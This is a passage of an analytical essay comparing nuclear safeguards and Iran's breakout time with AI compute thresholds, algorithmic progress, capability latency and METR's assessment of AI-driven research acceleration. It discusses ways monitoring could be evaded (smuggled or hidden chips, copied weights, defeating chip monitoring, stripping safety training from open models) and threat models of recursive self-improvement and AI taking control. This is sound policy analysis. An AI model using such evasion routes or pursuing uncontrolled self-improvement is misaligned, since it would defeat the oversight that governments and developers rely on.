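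Raising the figure would therefore make the Commission rely more on its power to designate individual models. Yet *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the February list put off further work on the criteria for designation. The annex still gives the Commission a legal basis to act, but providers have little guidance on how the Commission would weigh, say, a small model with excellent benchmark results against a larger one with millions of users.

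## Which lessons about fixed quantities apply to compute

Much like a significant quantity, a compute threshold is a published amount that officials use to decide where to look for a danger they can't measure directly. The definitions can also sound alike. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, defines a compute threshold as a quantity of compute "above which a violation becomes possible". Whether fifty years of experience with significant quantities can guide the use of compute thresholds depends on how closely compute resembles uranium.

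### Chips as centrifuges

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues compare enriching uranium with training an AI model. Uranium ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that ends up below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could monitor them.

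A footnote corrects this version's apparent comparison of chips to uranium. Chips do the processing, so they are more like centrifuges. A data centre is then the enrichment plant, training is enrichment, and the training data is the uranium.

A significant quantity is an amount of material, which inspectors can weigh and analyse long after the plant has made it. Training compute is a count of work already done, more like the total work done by the centrifuges than the stored uranium. Anyone who has a model's weights can count them, but the rule of thumb for estimating training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which the weights file doesn't record. So inspectors have to observe the chips while they run or rely on the developer's records.

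Sastry and colleagues think compute is in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology. Some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each item on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The comparison between nuclear material and AI compute breaks down in several places. Enriched uranium has few uses, whereas a capable model has many. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border, and inspectors can't identify them by their emissions. The most serious difference concerns released model weights, which have no obvious nuclear parallel. A government that obtains a bomb design still has to produce the material, and past cases show that the design alone is often not enough. Somebody who downloads a model's weights can skip the expensive training because the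 developer has already done it.

### The critics' case

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, makes three objections. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Second, AI has no input that governments can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced ones to China on a large scale, and competitors will eventually learn to make their own. Third, even a crude, outdated bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually as it performs better.

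Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, stress that AI development is widely spread. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Once a developer openly releases a model, little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safety training. Klyman and Piliero accept that bombs and advanced models both need finite physical inputs, and that governments could control who builds the most advanced models.

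The claim that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose goes too far, since Japan has done it for decades in a civil programme. The line between peaceful and military nuclear work is less sharp than that claim implies.

The objection about copying is stronger, but it applies to finished models. Belfield (2024) replies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a trained model may be intangible, but making one takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. Compute thresholds apply to training, so they can still help a government find a large training run, though they are of little use once the weights are public.

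AI's value is continuous, which is a problem for a compute threshold. If capability rises smoothly with compute, there may be no natural place to set one.

### What the number rests on

The significant quantity depends partly on judgement and partly on physics, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Even the NRDC's proposal to cut some values to an eighth stayed within physical limits.

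Compute thresholds have no such limits. The EU's two figures are snapshots of the models that developers had built when officials chose them.

Proposed compute thresholds for international AI agreements vary far more than the nuclear ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals whose thresholds differ by up to a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose starting regulation at 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25.

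*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They chose a low figure as a precaution because, they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

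The nuclear lesson doesn't apply here, because a guess about compute could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The American officials who proposed 8 and 25 kilograms in 1977 hadn't done a study either, but physics kept their guess from being that far off.

### What crossing it means

The IAEA treats a significant quantity as the amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, not as proof of one. The same lesson applies to compute thresholds that select models for closer review. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with such a threshold, under which auditors would test a model that exceeds it and examine the developer's security and management. People could misuse this threshold as they have misused the nuclear one, by assuming that every model above it is dangerous and every model below it is safe.

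A closer look at an AI model may settle less than an inspection of a nuclear plant, where inspectors can weigh and sample what they find. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's test results, and that the British government's AI safety institute says evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer questions about biology correctly but be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

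The lesson doesn't extend to bans. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, whatever the resulting model could do. This may be a sensible precaution when nobody can test a model before it exists, but the IAEA has never used its significant quantity as a legal limit.

### How fast a threshold ages

A given amount of training compute can do more every year, while eight kilograms of plutonium can do no more today than in 1977. The difference is due to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that lower the compute needed for a given level of capability. These include better network designs, a better balance between model size and the amount of data, more careful data cleaning, and training small models on the outputs of large ones.

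Researchers express the rate at which a capability's compute requirement falls as a multiple. At 3× a year, a capability that took nine units of compute two years ago took three units a year ago and takes one now.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate the rate. A researcher can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. The other way is to fit a statistical model relating compute, capability and release date across many AI models.

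The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3× a year. It covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds much faster progress in more recent models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×, also from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× from the falling price of running open models at a given level of performance, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, though strictly this is a rate for running models rather than training them.

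| Source | Rate per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, in MIRI | About 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | Compute for equivalent performance |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3× | Running open models |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2–50×) | Best guess for all training |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Models from 2023 to 2025 |
| MIRI | 20× (2–200×) | Forecast for the following year |

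The estimates are very uncertain even by their own 80 percent intervals, which are the ranges in brackets. Across the pre-training studies that Epoch AI collected, the error bars run from 1.1× to 300× a year.

The main problem is a shortage of data. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy to track a trend for long. A trend line may therefore pass through only a handful of models, and some imply absurd rates of progress, such as 30,000× a year. Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. On the other hand, the estimates don't fully capture improvements made after pre-training.

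One of the statistical models assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the published one.

Epoch AI still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because different methods support it. It also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does substantially better on a widely used test of knowledge. That comparison implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

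MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it measures how quickly later models match a capability that an earlier model has reached. On the web forum LessWrong, a commenter on a version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match these two with less. The objection is a good reason not to treat 60× per year as the general pace of invention. But a regulator who wants to know how soon other developers can reach a known capability with less compute needs a catch-up rate, regardless of why that rate is high.

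Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for a published estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced a small language model's modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature still gave less than a hundredfold gain at small scales.

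They then trained transformers, the design underlying today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating from this, they attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. They conclude that progress at small scales has been far slower than researchers had assumed.

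If the finding is right, a threshold of 10^22 FLOP may become outdated more slowly than one of 10^25. Epoch AI takes the finding seriously but warns that the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. It also suspects that much of the progress came from better data, which the experiments largely left out.

### The same threshold two years later

A rate of 3× a year, near the low end of the estimates, is enough to show the effect on the EU's threshold. After two years, the capability that once took 10^25 FLOP needs only a ninth as much:

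10^25 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer could then train a model as capable as those the threshold was first meant to cover while using far less compute than the threshold, even without trying to avoid it. A model trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute would be as capable as one that would previously have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Real models show a similar pattern. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and they counted both as near the frontier in 2025. Both figures are below the EU's threshold, and each is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

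This is an argument for lowering the threshold, but the largest training runs are also growing, which is a reason to raise it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. Over two years, a government with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to raise it to 2.5 × 10^26 to keep pace with those models, but lower it to 1.1 × 10^24 to keep covering the same capability. Those two figures are more than 200-fold apart.

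Writers who borrow from the nuclear model disagree about which way a compute threshold should move because their aims differ. Belfield wants to supervise the leading companies and expects the threshold to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants to prevent anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models, and says that governments must lower the threshold if developers become able to train them with less compute.

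The nuclear values have needed no such adjustment. They are the same as in the IAEA's 1980 glossary, mainly because lowering them would cost money and reopen an old agreement. An institution can be that slow when the material doesn't change. Nuclear technology did improve over the same period, but Iran's better centrifuges shortened its breakout time without changing the significant quantity. In AI, better methods reduce the amount of compute needed for a given capability, so a compute threshold won't stay valid for decades. If a government revised its threshold as rarely as the IAEA does, the number would soon no longer mean what it did when officials chose it.

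### What revision costs

The formal process for changing a compute threshold can be simple. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without reopening the Act, and Heim and Koessler suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would require its parties to meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that a panel of experts could adjust the compute threshold when a model reached a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than the previous best. The panel would need a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The IAEA has no comparable procedure, so critics of the significant quantity have to argue their case from scratch each time.

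If crossing a compute threshold only means more paperwork, lowering it mostly adds work for developers and the officials who read their reports. Lowering a limit that inspectors have to enforce is more like lowering a significant quantity, because it gives the inspectors more to do. They would have to cover smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues already want every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility.

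Barnett argues that as dangerous capabilities need less compute, governments have to watch ever smaller clusters. He adds that if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would no longer work. Nuclear inspectors don't have to plan for a significant quantity that shrinks every year.

The nuclear lesson about the cost of revising a fixed quantity applies to international compute limits that depend on inspection, but much less to domestic reporting rules. Even a cheap revision can stall, as the EU's has.

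### What lies outside the declared facilities

Iraq passed its inspections while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. Checking declared amounts, however carefully, gives no information about undeclared ones. This lesson also applies to compute, and in some ways it matters more there.

Barnett describes several ways governments could lose track of chips. Smuggled chips leave no formal records. A state that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let foreigners into military data centres that contained AI chips. Even an honest state would have to convince its rivals that it had no large hidden stock. Tracking chips is easier because most of the world's AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres.

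After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA began to look well beyond states' accounts of their nuclear material. Al Ramiah and colleagues list environmental sampling, satellite images and public information among its current methods. Scholefield and colleagues suggest counterparts for AI, including satellite and infrared images of data centres, records of power use, customs and financial data, and inspections at short notice when one state suspects another.

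Environmental sampling has no good counterpart for AI compute. Uranium particles gave the IAEA evidence of undeclared nuclear work in Iran long after it had ended, but a training run leaves no such trace once the chips have stopped. Investigators would have to rely on records and witnesses.

Nuclear accounting also works because material can't multiply. If the books show ten kilograms and the store contains nine, one kilogram is missing. A trained model, however, can be copied any number of times. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so copying them is easy, and that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy even if it had. A state that breaks a nuclear agreement can hand over the material, but after an illegal training run, nobody could be sure that the state had given up the model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000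 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it, so governments would then have to start monitoring far smaller groups of chips.

### Safeguards as a model for international limits

Belfield borrows most directly from the nuclear system, proposing an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. The agency would promote beneficial AI and check that countries were developing it safely. Under the agreement, participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. The NPT similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to states without safeguards.

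Supplying chips may give exporters more lasting influence than supplying uranium does. New chips overtake old ones within a few years, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier can't rely on a stockpile. Belfield also expects AI oversight to grow gradually, as the IAEA's system did. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement came 13 years after the agency was founded. An AI agency might start by checking that companies had published what they promised, and test data centre inspections later.

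Belfield acknowledges two weaknesses in the plan. China, one of the two leading AI powers, would probably stay outside it. The case for the plan would also be much weaker if significant algorithmic improvements made very large training runs less important. At the rates in the table, those improvements could become a serious problem before an agency had spent 13 years developing its inspections.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop training above a threshold anywhere in the world. They borrow the idea of binding limits from the NPT and the idea of a technical body that checks them from the IAEA. Their version would have a chip registry, production quotas and data centre audits. Chips could also contain a built-in cap or need a licence to keep working, whereas the IAEA can report a violation but can't switch off a centrifuge. Al Ramiah and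 colleagues concede that some of this hardware is not ready to use.

The claim that the IAEA's methods make violations detectable in practice overstates the agency's record. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme before 1991 and have been unable to enter Iran's damaged sites since 2025.

Scholefield and colleagues adapt a different part of the IAEA's work. The agency sends experts to nuclear plants to judge how seriously an organisation takes safety by interviewing staff and reviewing procedures. Their treaty would require similar audits of AI developers, alongside tests of the models by government safety institutes. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. An imperfect threshold would do less harm under this treaty than under a ban because the treaty relies less on the threshold, but it relies more on tests that the researchers describe as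 immature.

Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The parties could change these figures. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or undermines the monitoring, to keep a given amount of compute from becoming more dangerous every year.

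Nuclear safeguards include no such restriction, because inspectors track nuclear material rather than physicists. Barnett thinks governments would need something like it to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors might have to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, which is more feasible while relatively few people can advance frontier AI. This monitoring would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

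## Capability latency: estimating how soon dangerous AI could be built

Capability latency is the estimated time an actor would need to develop a specific dangerous capability, starting from the AI it now has. Some writers call it AI breakout time. (Engineers also use "latency" for the delay before a model responds.) A government can use a compute threshold to decide which training runs to examine. A latency estimate is meant to help it judge how long it has before someone could build the capability it wants to prevent.

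### The parts of an estimate

A complete estimate of capability latency specifies who is trying, what they start with, which capability they want, and how they would build it. Estimates of Iran's breakout time have the same parts, although officials seldom state them all.

| Part | Iran's breakout time | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Iran's government | A well-funded team defying an international pause |
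| Starting point | The uranium and centrifuges that inspectors last recorded | The best model the team can download |
| End point | One significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium | AI that can do AI research without people |
| Means | Enrichment at known plants | Training on the chips the team already has |

An estimate that lacks any of these parts is ambiguous. In February 2026 Steve Witkoff said that Iran was a week from bomb-making material, without saying which centrifuges it would use. Similarly, "dangerous AI is two years away" could mean that the leading company will build it in two years if nobody interferes, or that a small group with stolen weights would need two years under a ban. A government negotiating a pause needs the second figure, but most forecasters publish the first.

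The estimate depends just as much on the end point chosen, because a model that could help a novice make a pathogen and a model that could run an AI laboratory by itself might be built years apart.

### A pause built on breakout time

In September 2026, a writer on the web forum LessWrong proposed designing an AI pause the way negotiators designed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The writer worked quickly, hoping to get people thinking about the idea before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that month.

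Governments that want a pause could freeze each company at its present level, ban a particular dangerous capability, or cap the chips a company holds or the compute in a training run. The author objects that none of these limits accounts for how quickly someone could get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. A model 80 percent of the way there might be harmless, yet it could help a rogue team cover the rest before anyone noticed. The author would therefore set the limit low enough that a skilled team with ample resources would still need a long time to reach dangerous AI.

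The Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of one year. For AI, the author wants an estimated capability latency of two to three years at the very least, so that the true figure is at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. In the author's view, a pause meant to give three years that gave only one would be better than a pause meant to give one year that gave four months. A year is meant to give slow institutions time to react. The author admits that this figure is somewhat arbitrary, and supports it mainly by observing that many organisations hold top-level meetings once a year.

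Governments could lengthen the latency by permitting less capable models or fewer chips. The author suggests that a pause allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 and a given number of chips might leave as much time as one allowing an older Anthropic model, Fable 5.0, and twice as many chips. The Iran deal similarly limited both uranium and centrifuges. Its negotiators could calculate how a change in one limit would offset a change in the other, but nobody has measured the equivalent trade-off between models and chips.

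The limit could also go down. In the author's toy example, governments permit Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7, and somebody then leaks a method that makes AI training 20 percent more efficient. The authority should strongly consider ordering Model 8's weights destroyed and lowering the limit to Model 7. If a rogue developer instead published the weights of a model above the limit, the authority could not get them back, so it would reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

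The target is hard to meet by the author's own estimates. The author believes that, at the current pace, full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors without human help) is one to two years away. A freeze at the September 2026 frontier would therefore leave too little time, so the author's "gut instinct" is to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

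If governments destroyed every closed model more capable than the best open-weight model, developers could still start from the open-weight one, which by one estimate is six to eight months behind. Adding that lag to the one to two years gives a latency of 18 to 32 months. Destroying closed models might therefore raise the latency to two years but not three, and reaching three would also require restricting chips. This estimate assumes that a rogue team could work as fast as today's leading companies, but a team with far fewer chips would probably be slower.

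Two other problems are harder to fix with a bigger margin. The plan relies on destroying weights, which Barnett thinks nobody can yet verify. It also changes its end point. It first defines dangerous AI as AI that could take control from humans or enable mass-casualty attacks, but bases its two-to-three-year target on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, the ability to carry out biological attacks, or both. A pause could leave three years before one of these capabilities and six months before another.

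### Whether nuclear progress is steady

The argument for a bigger margin than Iran's is that AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Enrichment supposedly doesn't work this way, since each pound of enriched uranium takes the same work as the last, and having half of what a bomb needs doesn't make the other half faster to produce.

This is roughly true of a plant that keeps turning the same feed into the same product with the same machines, but not of the whole route to a bomb. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, but the Arms Control Association has said that reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort. This is why the Iran deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent. The paper's central idea, that a limit has to be well short of the danger because the last part goes quickly, therefore applies to both AI and uranium.

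AI still differs from enriched uranium in that a trained model can speed up the development of its successor by writing code and running experiments. Analysts also knew from physics how the effort of enrichment varies from stage to stage, and could include this in their estimates before Iran had enriched anything. Nobody has an equivalent curve for AI, so forecasters have to infer one from the current rate of progress.

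### How far behind the open models are

Anyone can build on open-weight models, so it matters how far they lag behind the leading ones. But the lag is six to eight months during a race, when every developer is advancing. The author attributes part of it to distillation, which lets competitors cheaply get to within a generation or two of the leaders, and thinks Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation. If a pause stopped only the leaders, the others would catch up.

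Estimating latency from the lag between leading and open developers also requires estimating how long the leaders will take to reach a dangerous capability. If they needed a year and open developers stayed six to eight months behind, anyone could download a model with that capability in 18 to 20 months.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the frontier. They start from a scaling law for a model's prediction error, or loss, where C is training compute in FLOP:

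loss ≈ 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor of 1.7, so each further increase reduces loss by less. One analysis compares a developer that always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods. With the analysis's numbers, the gap in loss between them widens for a little over three years and then shrinks. With an older scaling law, it widens for about ten years.

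They found some support in commercial models, since the best of those that are cheap to run had come close to the best overall on a test of knowledge. The evidence on cheap training was inconclusive. They also doubt that their argument holds for models that learn by practising or from their own synthetic data, and much recent progress has come from such training. The argument is a reason to expect open models to stay close behind, but not a basis for estimating the gap in months.

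A pause would also limit chips, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much that might slow the search for better methods. It catalogues 36 innovations used in pre-training two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. Researchers could have developed about half of them with either only eight H100 chips or no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

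The estimates leave out failed experiments and secret work at closed laboratories, so the true requirements may have been higher. The requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s. But Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The LessWrong proposal would therefore also prohibit research on more efficient methods, though its author expects some people to continue illicitly.

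### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

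Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

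The effect of that uncertainty on a latency estimate is large. Suppose a dangerous capability was four years away at the old pace:

| Pace compared with the old one | Time needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 4 years |
| 1.3 times | About 3 years 1 month |
| Twice | 2 years |
| 3 times | 1 year 4 months |
| Twice now, and doubling every year | About 1 year 3 months |

The last row describes self-acceleration. Over this distance, it leaves about as little time as a constant pace three times the old one.

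*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even when researchers set up experiments faster, they may still have to wait for training runs.

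AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Like many reports of breakout time, this summary is easy to remember but omits a condition, here that the estimate covers well-specified tasks.

### What Anthropic removed

The study's terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing material. This omission is awkward for estimating latency, because one of the most important findings for that purpose is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration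 over the next year.

Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation serves its commercial interest, but it is also plausible, because a full account of how a company speeds up its research could shorten everyone else's latency. The IAEA can publish the size of Iran's uranium stock without this problem, since the figure doesn't help anyone enrich uranium faster.

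The company's public estimate had also been less informative than its private one. According to Brinsa, its public report that August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below a doubling and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

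### A single change or a feedback loop

If Anthropic sped up once, latency became shorter once. If each model speeds up work on the next, latency will keep shrinking.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, argued after METR's report that Anthropic may simply have been late. The best models in the industry began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and then showed one of about the same size. On this view, each company sped up once, for the same reason. In 2024 nobody credited AI agents with the change, because they were not yet good enough.

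Other critics considered whether Anthropic's progress jumped when it introduced Mythos, its most powerful family of models. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump could explain the public models, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted them quite well.

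The unreleased models are good evidence against a jump alone. They are weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, which also implies that the faster pace will last. The main difference between that explanation and a feedback loop is that only a feedback loop would make the pace keep rising, and a year of data is too little to show whether that is happening. METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up supports the feedback explanation, but it depends partly on evidence that isn't public.

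In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

### Other companies and a forecast

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code.

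Agents' success rate on research tasks is only a rough guide to how much they speed up research. If tasks were equally long, had to be done in sequence, and took no time when an agent succeeded, a 46 percent success rate would make research about 1.9 times as fast. A stage with a 25 percent success rate would go only 1.3 times as fast, and people would still spend most of their time there. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, presumably ones they expect agents to complete.

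Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

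However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been using the term loosely for any help from AI, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. The October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it came from measurements.

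The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

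Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. That estimate is probably METR's. If so, the forecast and the assessment are not independent evidence, and nostalgebraist's objection applies to both.

### The closing window

A latency estimate is useful only if governments can act within the estimated time. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments' ability to restrain AI is shrinking, whether or not they decide to use it. He identifies 15 developments that could eliminate that ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

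| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain much from running longer; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can run without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips, or of new ones; training spread across many small clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of world power |
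| Reversible | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Most of the reversible developments are political, while those that are almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software. The developments also make one another worse. For example, a more efficient training method does more damage if a government has lost track of many chips, because there is more unmonitored hardware to run it on.

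Barnett thinks governments can't wait for a clear warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict before training what a model will be able to do. He recommends that governments locate existing chips now, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, and make developers report what their models can do. None of this would stop AI development, and he considers the burden today relatively small.

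Barnett himself offers some of the counterarguments. Chip manufacturing is unlikely to spread soon, because new processes have historically taken decades to mature. A government would also struggle to recruit many of the few leading researchers into a secret programme without being noticed. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Leaders who reject such inspections of AI today may accept them if they become frightened enough, and job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI. Political support for restraining AI could therefore grow even as the technical means of doing so diminish.

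Acting early also has more drawbacks than the recommendations suggest. Barnett would limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would make chips easier to track but also make small firms and universities more dependent on a few cloud companies. A government that waits learns more about what AI can do, and some of the feared developments may not happen. This is a good argument against burdensome restrictions now, but a weaker one against keeping a register of chips, which is cheap to start and hard to reconstruct later.

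### The missing end point

Much of the reasoning behind breakout time also applies to AI. Officials can set a limit well before the danger, combine limits on what an actor has with limits on how fast it can work, and compare the remaining time with the time they need to notice and respond. They can also aim for more time than they think they need, as the LessWrong post does.

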